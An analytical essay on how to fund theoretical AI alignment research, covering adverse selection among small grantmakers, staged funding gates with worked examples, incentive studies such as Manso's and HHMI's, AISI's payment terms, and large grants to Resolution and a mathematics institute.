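Large funders may have good reasons for declining the projects they do. If so, small grantmakers who look for neglected projects will tend to end up funding ones with hidden flaws, a problem known as adverse selection. They should worry about this more when the large funder is good at telling good projects from bad ones.

Suppose a regrantor thinks a project has a 50 per cent chance of being good, then learns that a large funder rejected it. If that funder rejects 80 per cent of bad projects but only 40 per cent of good ones, her estimate should fall to one in three. If it rejects 95 per cent of both because it rarely funds theory, her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Open Philanthropy doubted its ability to judge conceptual proposals, so a regrantor should give less weight to its refusals of such proposals than to its refusals of, say, software projects.

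Many funding gaps don't reflect a refusal. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that a good organisation may still need money because the funder's staff haven't had time to investigate it, or because it could use more money well but not quite well enough to meet the funder's standard. The same grantmaker knew specific things that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. A small grantmaker would want this information but may be unable to get it, since some of it is private.

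The anonymous regrantor doesn't consider adverse selection very important. In the regrantor's experience, large sums go to prestigious, legible projects while many of the best cheap ones get nothing. This may be true, but anyone who often funds rejected projects has an incentive to believe it. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, considered the question more carefully when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship. He noted that existing funders had missed the project, and saw no adverse selection in funding it.

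One reader of the regrantor's post replied that deferring to other funders has a drawback too, because it can lead funders to count the same evidence twice. Suppose funder A reads a theory proposal and rejects it over a supposed error in the argument. Funder B hasn't read it but rejects it because A did. Funder C sees two rejections and treats them as two independent judgments, although only A has read the proposal. If A misunderstood the argument, all three are wrong. The reader also thought that a grantmaker who ignores other funders completely will overrate her own grantees, and saw no alternative to deciding case by case how much to defer.

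It helps to ask why a funder declined. If A says that a proof fails at the fourth step, the regrantor can have someone check it, and A's opinion no longer matters. If A says that the researcher misled a previous funder, the regrantor should probably give this a lot of weight even if she loves the theory. She learns much less from "we didn't find it promising", especially if A has never funded anything similar.

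For most of the theory grants in the table, nobody has published whether a large funder had turned the recipient down. Small grantmakers found Timaeus, a theory group, before the largest funder did, but that doesn't show they can pick successful projects among those that funder has rejected. To test this, Manifund or Lightcone Commons could ask applicants which funders have already refused them and why, then compare the results of previously refused grantees with those of other grantees a few years later.

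### Backing people one knows

The anonymous regrantor reasons that if conceptual work can't be checked by experiment, a grantmaker may learn more from years of conversation with a researcher than from any proposal. People who do good work often become friends and collaborators, so the regrantor can observe their skill and character over a long time. The regrantor therefore doesn't treat friendship as an important conflict of interest, but won't fund partners or potential partners.

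Li's study of NIH reviewers offers some support for this, since their knowledge of related work slightly outweighed their favouritism. But those reviewers sat on committees whose other members could object. A regrantor who overrates a friend faces no such check, and later results are unlikely to correct her if the work is conceptual. Manifund does publish its regrantors' reasoning. For example, when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects.

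In SFF's 2025 round, MIRI's president was a recommender and MIRI received $1,607,000, of which only $46,000 came from the track he served on. SFF publishes totals for each track but not for each recommender, so outsiders can only roughly check whether a conflict of interest affected a grant.

Grantmakers' personal networks also limit who gets a chance. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explains that Lightcone chose evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and their referees. Such evaluators can quickly find out whether someone is competent, but a brilliant mathematician in Nairobi whom none of them has met starts at a disadvantage. Even regrantors who decide alone depend on other people's opinions. Thomas Larsen, for example, backed the acausal research project after asking several people he trusted about the team.

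Manifund recognises the problem. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, its list of people it hoped to recruit for 2026, it asks for candidates who would extend its network into other fields, countries and age groups. Adding one complexity theorist or philosopher of science from outside the AI safety community would probably help unknown theorists more than adding five people who already work in it.

The donors overlap as well. Tallinn paid for most of the SFF and Lightspeed grants and pledged $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if others matched it. He gives his recommenders wide freedom, but a theorist who applies to all three programmes still relies largely on his money. If he lost interest in AI safety, many of the apparently independent backers would have much less to give.

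### Small grants for long problems

A small grant can be enough to get a project started. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems might be conscious, so that Long didn't have to spend that time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, an organisation that works on the same subject, and it has since raised more than $2 million. A theorist could use a similar grant to find out whether an idea is worth several years of work.

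Paying for those years is harder. A researcher living on $50,000 a year would need five grants of the anonymous regrantor's usual maximum size to work for as long as debate took to become a theorem. If each of the four renewals had an 80 per cent chance, she would have only a 41 per cent chance of getting them all. She would also have to keep producing something to show her backers, which would bring back the pressure towards safe projects that she had hoped to escape.

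A theorist could reduce the risk by finding several backers, but she would spend more time on applications. SFF makes larger grants, but a round takes six to eight months and its recommenders change each round. James Payor won substantial support in both 2023 and 2025. ALTER received $339,900 in 2023 but only $82,000 from SFF in 2025, of which $22,000 depended on raising the same amount elsewhere. A theorist would be taking a considerable risk by giving up a secure university post for money this unpredictable.

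## Can theoretical research be paid for in stages?

A funder that pays in stages sets aside the whole sum and states the conditions for each payment at the start. It can then stop after spending a modest amount. A theorist who lives on a series of small grants also receives her money in stages, but nobody tells her what she must show to get the next grant.

### What a gate is worth

Suppose theory projects cost £1 million each and have a 10 per cent chance of success. A funder who pays for whole projects can expect 0.1 successes per £1 million. Now suppose the funder decides after the first £250,000 whether to continue each project, and that it stops 60 per cent of the projects that would have failed and continues 90 per cent of those that would have succeeded.

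Of 100 such projects, 10 would succeed and 90 would fail. The gate passes 9 of the 10 and 36 of the 90. The funder pays £250,000 for each of the 100 projects and another £750,000 for each of the 45 that continue, an average of £587,500 per project started. It gets 0.153 successes per £1 million, about 50% more than if it had funded every project in full.

But if the gate passes only half of the eventual successes, the figure falls to 0.090, and the funder would do better without a gate.

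| Eventual successes that pass | Expected cost per project | Successes per £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | £1,000,000 | 0.100 |
| 90% | £587,500 | 0.153 |
| 56% (break-even) | £562,000 | 0.100 |
| 50% | £557,500 | 0.090 |
| 40% | £550,000 | 0.073 |

In the last row, the gate stops good and bad projects at the same rate, so it works like a lottery. This does harm because the funder has already spent £250,000 on each project the gate stops. Staging therefore helps only where early signs are informative, and in theoretical research they often aren't. A funder who had given the 2018 debate proposal two years to produce a theorem that didn't assume unlimited computing power would have stopped it three years before the proof arrived.

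The funder could move the gate earlier or later. If it came after £100,000 and still stopped 60 per cent of the failures, it would need to pass only about 47 per cent of the successes to break even. After £500,000, it would need to pass about 72 per cent. An earlier gate can therefore be less accurate and still break even, but a theorist has less to show by then.

It is hard to tell how accurate a gate is, because the funder sees which of the projects it continued fail but can't see whether the ones it stopped would have succeeded. The savings also matter only if there are other projects worth funding. With the accurate gate, £10 million pays for about 17 projects instead of 10. If only ten theorists are worth funding, the funder has £4.1 million left over and can expect 0.9 successes instead of 1.

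### How a gate changes the work

This calculation assumes that researchers do the same work with or without a gate. If they instead respond to the gate by choosing safer problems, and the chance of the kind of success the funder wants drops from 10 to 6 per cent, even the accurate gate yields only 0.094 successes per £1 million, fewer than with no gate.

A researcher doesn't have to be timid to respond this way. Suppose she has two years and wants as many results as possible. A familiar method produces a result in half of all years. A new method has a 35 per cent chance of being right, in which case it produces a result every year. Otherwise it never does. If she sticks to the familiar method, she can expect one result. If she tries the new method in the first year and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, she can expect 1.025, so trying the new method is slightly better.

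Now suppose the funder announces that it will end the grant if the first year produces no result. The researcher can then expect 0.75 results from the familiar method and 0.70 from the new one, so she chooses the familiar method instead, and the funder never hears about the new one.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone in this position. In his model, an employer hires a worker for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The worker can do nothing, use a familiar method, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. The employer sees only the results.

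The cheapest way to encourage the new method is to pay nothing for success in the first period and reward success in the second, so a worker who succeeds only in the second period earns more than one who succeeds only in the first. A bonus for early success would encourage the worker to use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed at first. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the employer may even have to pay for early failure, because it suggests that the worker tried the new method.

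The employer also has to commit to this arrangement in advance. A series of short contracts can get a worker to repeat a familiar method as cheaply as one long contract can. But short contracts always do worse than the best long contract at getting the worker to try a new method, and sometimes they can't do it at all. This is a problem for a funder who offers a theorist one year of funding and an informal promise to consider renewal.

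Manso accepts that employers should sometimes stop workers, because the threat of being stopped discourages idleness as well as exploration. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the worker minds using the new method. If the new method takes her far more effort than the familiar one, the threat drives her away from it, but if she is happy to use it, the threat may just keep her working. Many theorists like their own speculative problems much more than routine research, so the threat may harm them less than one would expect.

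The employer in the model can't see what the worker does and has to use failure as a clue. A grantmaker can read drafts, and if she can tell a serious attempt from a wasted year, she can reward the attempt directly without having to reward failure. Serious attempts are easier to recognize in mathematical projects than in conceptual ones.

### The lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and admitted that he had never tried anywhere else. The school was the best location, but only with a very different recipe and price, so someone who moved there would probably earn less at first.

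Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different payment terms, in a laboratory currency worth 100 francs to the dollar.

| Payment | Participants | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game stops after ten rounds if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
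| The same, with 250 francs in compensation if it stops | 78 | 65% |

Participants who earned nothing from the first ten rounds could fail in them without losing pay. In those rounds, they chose a location other than the business district 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for participants who shared in all profits. They also made the highest average profits but took home the least pay of the first three groups. The threat of being stopped cut this kind of experimenting from 82 to 47 per cent.

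People might have taken the contract as a hint that the manager's advice was poor. To check, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and used a die roll to assign each person one of them. Of those assigned the late-profits contract, 69 per cent still ended at the school.

The benefit of compensation is less certain. The last two percentages in the table leave out people whose game stopped halfway. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten rounds, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, but the harm from the threat remained clear.

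That harm depended on the threshold. Participants could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, so the safest way to pass was to stay there. If they could have passed only by exploring, the threat might have pushed them to leave. A theory grant would repeat the mistake if it required, for example, two submitted papers, because a competent researcher can meet that condition by extending her previous work.

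Participants in the lemonade-stand experiment saw their profits after every round, and the whole session took about an hour and paid $24 on average. A theorist may wait years for comparable feedback. The experiment also guaranteed that a better location existed, whereas a funder of theory has to consider that there may be no better approach to find, in which case stopping early is better for everyone. The experiment is good evidence that badly placed gates discourage exploration, but it doesn't show how much exploration a particular theory deserves.

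The fixed-wage group's results are also a reason not to simply remove every condition. Only 55 per cent of that group kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent of those who would share in the later profits. Theorists usually care about their subject and their reputation, so a fixed income would probably cause less carelessness among them than among the experiment's participants, who were running a simulated lemonade stand.

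### What a theorist could show at a gate

Theory produces intermediate results, and a funder could make payments conditional on several kinds of them. This could apply to both hypothetical applicants from the Alignment Project's call, the mathematician extending a debate theorem and the philosopher asking when several AI systems count as one agent.

| Milestone | Example | How a grantee could game it |
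|---|---|---|
| A precise problem statement | The philosopher lists cases that any good definition must get right | Choose cases that an easy definition already covers |
| A special case proved | The mathematician proves the theorem for one new class of problems | Pick a class that avoids the real difficulty, or one he solved before applying |
| A counterexample | Two systems that a leading definition wrongly treats as one agent | Refute a definition that nobody holds |
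| A written reason for abandoning an approach | An argument that no definition based only on shared goals can work | Blame the problem for a lack of effort |
| An outside expert's reading | A specialist's report on a draft | Suggest a friendly reader, or write the draft to please a known one |

Solving a special case of the problem is the most useful milestone for formal work, and the closest theory comes to a prototype. How much it reveals depends on whether the case contains the hard part of the problem. Before the work starts, the mathematician and the funder could ask another complexity theorist which case she would be surprised to see solved, then choose one together. This makes the milestone harder to game, but it also commits the mathematician to a case that may turn out to be the wrong one, so he needs permission to propose a replacement.

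A problem statement suits conceptual work better, since stating the problem well may be most of the achievement. But a researcher can easily make a statement precise by leaving out the difficult parts, so the funder could ask the philosopher to include two cases on which experts disagree and to explain why her list doesn't settle them in advance.

Researchers have a conflict of interest when reporting counterexamples and reasons for abandoning an approach. Suppose the philosopher discovers that her favourite definition fails. Other researchers would benefit from knowing this, but if the discovery ends her grant, she has a good reason to spend another six months trying to repair the definition before mentioning the problem. A funder that wants honest reports therefore has to treat a clear failure as successful work, even when it decides not to pay for further work on that approach.

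Compensation for stopping would help here. In the first example, the accurate gate stops 55 of the 100 projects. Giving the researchers on each stopped project a further £50,000 to write up what went wrong and find other work would raise the expected cost per project from £587,500 to £615,000. The funder would still get 0.146 successes per £1 million, far more than without a gate. The payment should depend on the write-up so that it doesn't reward researchers simply for giving up.

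Review by an outside reader is the most flexible test, because the reader can recognise progress that nobody thought to write into the agreement. But qualified readers are scarce and may favour their own tradition, so the funder should choose them itself and ask specific questions. Loyalty is less likely to sway a reader's answer to "Has the researcher answered the objection you raised in March?" than to "Is this promising?"

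For conceptual projects, I would expect none of these milestones to predict success well enough for an automatic gate.

 They can still inform a person who reads the work and then decides.

### Gates on effort and hiring

A funder can also make payments depend on whether the work is happening at all, such as whether a group has hired its second researcher, or whether a philosopher has held a workshop and written up what people said. These conditions don't test whether a theory is true, but they let the funder identify projects that have quietly stopped.

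Such a gate saves less than a good test of results but is much safer. Suppose it comes after £250,000 has been spent, passes every project that would eventually succeed, and stops only the 10 per cent of failures in which the team never properly formed. The expected cost then falls to £932,500, and the funder gets 0.107 successes per £1 million. The gain is small, but the funder can get it without judging any theory, and the researcher has no reason to choose an easier problem.

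Making payments conditional on effort can also cause problems. A researcher who owes a note every month may write one even when there is nothing useful to report. A group that must hire by June may take a mediocre candidate in May when a much better one would be free in September. It therefore makes sense to apply hiring conditions only to the money that would pay for the new hire, so that a delay postpones that spending without threatening the funding of existing staff.

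Staged funding causes problems when a funder writes a condition on effort but enforces it as a condition on results. Requiring a monthly report on a proof is reasonable, but requiring one proved lemma a month assumes that lemmas can be proved on a schedule. The grantee should also know whether funding can stop between stages for reasons unrelated to her work, as happened when ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition because commercial AI had improved.

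### The Alignment Project's monthly payments

The Alignment Project pays grantees in stages under a government contract. They receive their money monthly in arrears, after they have reported against milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In exceptional cases the institute will consider one payment in advance. When a project ends, institute staff check a final report to see whether the grantee has met all the agreed outcomes.

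AISI probably didn't have theorists in mind when it chose these terms. Its Challenge Fund originally paid grantees only on completion. After hearing from applicants, AISI switched to paying monthly in arrears, partly to ease the cash flow of smaller organisations. This was an improvement, but grantees still have to cover each month's costs before they are paid.

Under the standard contract from DSIT, the department that funds the institute, a grantee must do and pay for each month's work before claiming the money. The claim is due by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. The contract covers only the grants that DSIT pays for, and other members of the coalition may use different terms.

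For example, suppose three theorists with no savings have a six-month grant of £150,000, starting in January. Their salaries total £25,000 a month, due on the last day of each month. They claim January's costs in the middle of February. If approval takes a week and the department takes its full 30 days to pay, the money arrives around 22 March. By then they have had to pay two months of salaries, so they need £50,000 from elsewhere, a third of the grant. If approval takes three weeks, March's salaries also come due before the money arrives, and they need £75,000.

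The gap doesn't close after the first payment, because each new month's salaries come due before the next payment arrives. An advance for January would not close it either, because the group would have to pay salaries for both February and March before February's money arrived in late April. The advance would help only if the institute let the group keep it as a float and deducted it from the final payments.

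A university can easily wait two months for £50,000. The theorists AISI chose to highlight work at Yale, MIT and Stanford, so their success is weak evidence of how an independent group would manage. Such a group might not get as far as the contract. AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would check applicants' finances and reject those that looked unstable. This protects public money, but the groups that most need an advance are also the most likely to fail the check.

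The monthly reports may be easier to manage. The contract's payment schedule has a space beside each month where the institute and the grantee can enter sensible deliverables. The philosopher could promise to examine one existing definition a month and report what she finds. AISI accepts research papers as deliverables and says it has no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

Changing direction is harder. Under the DSIT contract, the grantee may not change the funded activities, but the department may, with reasonable written notice. After a review, it can also redefine the performance measures, cut the grant or ask for a plan to put things right. It can end the grant for its own convenience with 30 working days' notice, instead of the three months in its general terms. A mathematician who finds a more useful theorem than the one he promised therefore needs the institute's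 agreement before he pursues it. A sympathetic official could agree quickly, but the mathematician can't count on that when he applies.

If a team can't complete its project, AISI says that a formal review may lead the funders to end the grant or ask for a partial refund, unless the team has valid reasons. A proof that the promised theorem is false ought to be a valid reason, but AISI doesn't say so in its answer. A small group would want to know before signing, because it may have already spent the money on salaries by the time it is asked for a refund. It has little chance of getting better terms, since AISI describes the department's contract as standard and non-negotiable.

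The timetable leaves little room for early failure. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The participants who did best in the lemonade stand game could fail for half of it without penalty. A theorist with a six-month grant and monthly reviews has no such period unless her milestones reward honest attempts. She can still do useful work, particularly if she starts with a problem that is nearly ready, but she would be unwise to begin a five-year problem on these terms.

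A government has to show that it spent public money on what it said it would, and paying in arrears protects it from people who take a grant and do nothing. Both concerns are about whether grantees do the work, so a funder could address them with receipts, short monthly notes and an audit, and judge the theory itself in one serious review after a year or two.

Readers can't tell from the written terms how strictly the institute's staff apply them. One official might accept "two definitions tried, both failed, reasons attached" as a good month's work, while another might ask for something that looks more like progress. The institute could find out by surveying its grantees anonymously after the last payment and asking whether they had changed their research to meet a milestone.

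## Should funders back people for long terms?

A funder can skip most of these checkpoints if it chooses a researcher carefully at the start and then leaves her alone for years. Grants of this kind usually combine a long term with the freedom to change the project. The best-known schemes offer both, so it is hard to tell which one matters, but a funder can offer either alone.

| | For a described project | Free to change |
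|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | Alignment Project grants, mostly six to 24 months | The anonymous regrantor's small grants to capable people without a plan |
| Five years or more | The longest NIH project grants, at five years | Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointments, now seven years |

The researcher in the earlier example has a familiar method that averages half a result a year and a new one with a 35 per cent chance of being right. If the new method is right, it would yield one result every year. After one year she knows whether it works. If it doesn't, she can go back to the familiar method if her grant is unrestricted, but she has to carry on with the new one if the grant pays for one described project.

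| Grant | Expected results, familiar method | Expected results, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, one project | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Two years, free | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Five years, one project | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Five years, free | 2.50 | 3.05 |

A longer grant alone doesn't make the new method worth trying, because a researcher who can't switch back to the familiar method risks more years on it. With the freedom to switch back, the new method is barely worth trying over two years, but over five it gives 22 per cent more expected results than the familiar one. Theorists also learn more slowly than this example assumes. If a theorist needed three years to find out whether the new method worked, a five-year grant with that freedom would not be long enough (2.40 expected results against 2.50), but a seven-year grant would be (3.75 against 3.50).

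The example assumes that she works hard whatever the grant's terms and recognises failure. A theorist attached to her idea could spend all seven years on it, and nobody would be entitled to stop her.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence on long, flexible grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical scientists and tolerates early failure, as Manso's theory recommends. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH project grants.

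The researchers in the comparison group had won prestigious prizes for young scientists, so they were also rising stars. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the prizewinners whose careers had looked most like the HHMI investigators' before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed afterwards.

The HHMI investigators published about 39 per cent more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and about 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the 1 per cent most cited. They also published about 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after allowing for the papers' age, than the least-cited paper each scientist had written before the appointment. They were more likely to change the direction of their research.

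HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind, which makes the rise in flops weaker evidence of gambling than it is often taken to be. Suppose a scientist would have written 100 papers without HHMI funding, including one big hit and ten flops. At these rates, she writes 139 with it, including about two hits and 13.5 flops. Her share of hits rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent, while her share of flops stays at about 10 per cent. The steady share of flops does count against the idea that HHMI simply made people better at research, since better researchers should have had a smaller share.

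The study can't show which part of the HHMI package made the difference. HHMI's grants were longer, larger and less restrictive than NIH's, and HHMI also chose different people. The weighting can only balance what the records contain, such as earlier publications. If HHMI's judges could tell that someone was about to make a discovery, that person would have done well on an NIH grant too.

The extra money probably matters less for theory. A biologist can use it to hire staff and buy equipment, but a philosopher working on the definition of an agent mainly needs a salary. If money explains most of HHMI's success, a funder of theory should expect a smaller gain from copying its grants.

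### What professors say they would do

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors about hypothetical grants in order to separate a grant's length from its amount. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 large research institutions, and about 3 per cent completed the survey. The final sample was 4,175 professors in fields ranging from engineering to history.

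Each professor imagined receiving a grant whose size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) were set at random. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The options included taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving into less familiar areas.

Doubling the length of the grant reduced the share of professors who chose to work faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36 per cent. It raised the share who chose riskier projects by less than 1 point, which could easily be chance. But the effect on risk-taking was about 7 points larger among tenured professors, who have permanent posts, than among the rest.

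Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand existing projects and slightly less likely to try new directions. Myers and Tham calculate that if a funder changed its grants by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent, a researcher's chance of choosing a given strategy would change by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. They valued an extra year at about $57,000, or 7 per cent of a grant of about $780,000. This is surprisingly little, given that funders advertise long grants as a great benefit.

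But these professors already had salaries averaging $157,000, and could count on an average of about $431,000 in research funding over the next five years. One more grant, however long, would not have changed their lives much. An independent theorist lives on her grant, so she would probably pay far more than 7 per cent for another year of it.

The finding about tenure is harder to apply to her. She has no permanent post, so she might stay cautious, like the untenured professors. But they have to satisfy a tenure committee on a timetable that no grant can change. She has no such committee to satisfy, and a seven-year grant would be the closest thing to tenure she could get.

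### Why the two studies can both be right

The HHMI study found large differences and the survey found small ones, but they made different comparisons. Every grant in the survey could pay for any research project. Myers and Tham compared short grants of this kind with long ones, and did not compare them with grants that pay only for a described project. The freedom to choose projects could therefore explain much of HHMI's success without affecting the survey results.

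Even short-term unrestricted money may encourage researchers to take risks. In the survey, 53 per cent of professors said they would take on riskier projects, compared with the 40 per cent expected if they had picked two of the five options at random. But professors may also like to think of themselves as bold, and the survey offered no restricted grant for comparison.

The two studies also covered different kinds of people. HHMI investigators had permanent posts or were well on the way to them, and the professors who responded to longer grants in the survey were tenured. Myers and Tham therefore regard the two results as consistent. They suspect that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do with the grant.

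The professors most willing to give up grant money for a longer term were those whose research was cheap, who had trouble raising funds elsewhere, who were patient and who disliked risk. The first three traits describe many independent theorists. If a funder offered $100,000 a year for seven years, few experimenters with large laboratories would apply, so the funder would not need to reserve part of its budget for theory.

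Attracting people who dislike risk may not be a serious drawback for a scheme meant to support bold ideas. Someone who hates not knowing how she will pay next year's rent can still be happy to spend five years on a theorem that may be false, as long as her rent is covered.

Long, small grants are rare in American universities. Of the 222,041 grants awarded between 2000 and 2012 that Myers and Tham studied, fewer than 1.5 per cent lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. On average, each additional year came with about $500,000 more. Funders may have good reasons for this, such as wanting to learn how a project is going before paying for more of it. But as a result, they have little experience with the design that would suit a theorist best.

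### Resolution's $160 million

The largest person-based grant in alignment went to an organisation, Resolution. It announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, a month after its launch according to Pirate Wires' *resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving says it wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them, and this was its largest grant for AI safety.

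Resolution has a base grant of $108 million from Coefficient Giving, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The conditions on that second sum, about a third of the total, concern the organisation's growth and not whether its theories turn out to be right. They may, however, tempt managers to hire too quickly.

Resolution's announcement gives no term in years. Its founders hope to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years. If 60 people cost $500,000 each per year, including computing, the base would last about three and a half years and the whole grant a little over five. Heavier spending on computing could shorten this considerably. Coefficient Giving did set terms for two other recent grants, which gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. None of these periods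 is long by HHMI's standards.

A seven-year term might be of little use to Resolution anyway. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will most likely arrive within two or three years. If he is right, most of a seven-year grant would pay for work that came too late. But he also said it could take ten years or more, and that he hoped it would. A funder who gives real weight to that possibility still has a reason to support people for longer.

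Resolution has a lot of freedom to change its research. It plans to appoint a handful of research directors, who will report to Irving but largely decide their own teams' direction, culture and hiring. The final list of research areas will depend on who joins. Coefficient Giving chose Irving and his colleagues, who will in turn choose the directors. A theorist who joins may get a salary and several years of freedom without ever writing a grant proposal, but she first has to convince one of these people.

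### How Resolution mixes theory and experiments

Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, any of which could fail. Several depend on proving that a training method is safe under stated conditions. One kind of theorem would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as an AI system trains for longer on more data. Resolution wants to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

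AI debate illustrates why theory and research on training are useful together. A theorem may establish that honest argument is the best strategy for two AI debaters, but it is no use to a developer if ordinary training never leads the debaters to that strategy. Timaeus's work on how networks learn might show which strategies training can reach and when a developer should intervene. The debate research might then show what the developer should aim for.

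Resolution argues for putting these groups in one organisation partly because, if separate, they might share ideas only every six months. That would allow very few exchanges before superintelligence if it arrives soon. Resolution also expects AI companies to demand good security before they share their most advanced models, and a large organisation can spread that cost over many projects.

Automation is the other reason for the size of the grant. Irving argues that AI could speed up theory more than experiments because a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try many proofs and get a clear answer each time. He also told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory. If he is right about both, a dollar spent on automated theory should add more than a dollar spent on the kinds of experiments companies already fund.

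This argument works better for formal theory than for conceptual work. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI systems lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. It plans to train models on examples of experts using that judgement. A mathematician extending a debate theorem can use AI to search for proofs, but until that plan succeeds, a philosopher asking when several AI systems count as one agent still has to decide which answers are good. Irving includes agent foundations and philosophy among Resolution's first research areas, but the main argument for the organisation's speed doesn't apply to conceptual work.

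### From running a competition to winning a grant

Three of Resolution's founders, including Irving, came from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. Resolution puts that fund at £30 million (about $40 million). Coefficient Giving has committed about four times as much to Resolution, which says the commitment came six weeks after the first conversation.

This has some merit because the founders, having run that competition, should know better than almost anyone who wants to work on alignment theory and what they propose. That knowledge would help them find good directors, and it could help them spend the small part of the grant they plan to give to researchers elsewhere.

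The Alignment Project's 60 teams can each make different mistakes, while researchers in one organisation share a chief scientist and probably many of his assumptions. Resolution tries to address this by letting its directors disagree. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would keep funding several areas even if one looked especially promising, because extra computing in a single area brings diminishing returns. This would help directors whose ideas Irving already considers worth including, but not theorists whose whole approach he rejects.

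The grant may also make it harder to start or staff other theory groups. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, and acknowledges that it may recruit the same scarce senior researchers that new organisations need as founders. It doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. It says it wants to support smaller groups and is looking for ways to create posts for young researchers with their own ideas.

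### A semester for mathematicians

The $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Tsimerman in 12 days will pay for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where he is scientific director. The institute aims to find precise ways to measure AI's risks. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of the most advanced models, according to Hemmadi (2026), *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

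The visitors stay only a semester, but they need long-term funding less than an independent theorist does, because most mathematics professors have secure posts to return to. Someone who finds a good problem in the Bay Area can spend the next five years on it at her university's expense. The institute pays to introduce her to the field, while her university provides the kind of security that was associated with a greater response to longer grants in Myers and Tham's survey. If even three of the 30 visitors kept working on AI safety, a fairly small grant could lead to many years of theoretical work.

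The visiting mathematicians may not keep working on alignment theory. Their colleagues at home will probably value a theorem in number theory more than a theorem about AI whose significance few of them can judge. Learning about AI from people who build it should make the visitors' mathematics more realistic, but it may also draw them towards problems that developers already recognise. Conceptual questions that nobody in the industry is asking could still be neglected.

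Tsimerman's career shows that a mathematician can move into AI safety. Hemmadi reports that Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI after winning the Fields Medal in July 2026. His institute will be a better test because it will show what happens to less famous mathematicians.

### Legible people instead of legible projects

A grantmaker who can't judge a theory may be able to judge the theorist, but some theorists are much easier to judge than others. Tsimerman has a medal, Irving has led research at major AI companies, and Irving's co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment. A philosopher with a new account of agency but no prizes is no better off than she was under ordinary review, because she now needs a convincing track record instead of a convincing plan.

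HHMI's success doesn't answer this objection, because its investigators and the scientists they were compared with were all already distinguished. The study gives some reason to think that such scientists do better work with long, flexible grants, but it can't show that unknown people would too.

Someone can also have a distinguished record without having shown the skills that alignment theory needs. Tsimerman's medal shows that he can solve extremely hard problems that other mathematicians have already stated. Alignment theorists also have to decide which problem to state, and what to assume about AI systems that don't exist yet. Irving's record is closer to alignment theory, since he has worked on debate for years and helped develop the method most companies use to train models from human feedback. But nobody knows yet whether debate will make a superintelligent system safe, so even his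 alignment record consists largely of work that other researchers respect.

The best reply is that past work is still the strongest evidence available when nobody can judge the project. Suppose one theorist in 20 will produce something useful. If reviewers give high marks to the proposals of 55 per cent of the useful theorists and 45 per cent of the others, a high mark raises a theorist's chance of being useful only from 5 to about 6 per cent. If 60 per cent of the useful theorists have a strong record, against 15 per cent of the others, a strong record raises that chance to about 17 per cent.

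A funder who accepts these numbers should prefer track records to proposals. But 40 per cent of the useful theorists have no strong record, and looking only at records will miss all of them. Each theorist without a strong record has about a 2.4 per cent chance of being useful, roughly a seventh of the chance for someone with one. So if an unknown theorist costs less than a seventh as much to support, she is the better investment. This is plausible when she works from home on $60,000 a year and the established theorist wants a well-paid team and a large computing budget.

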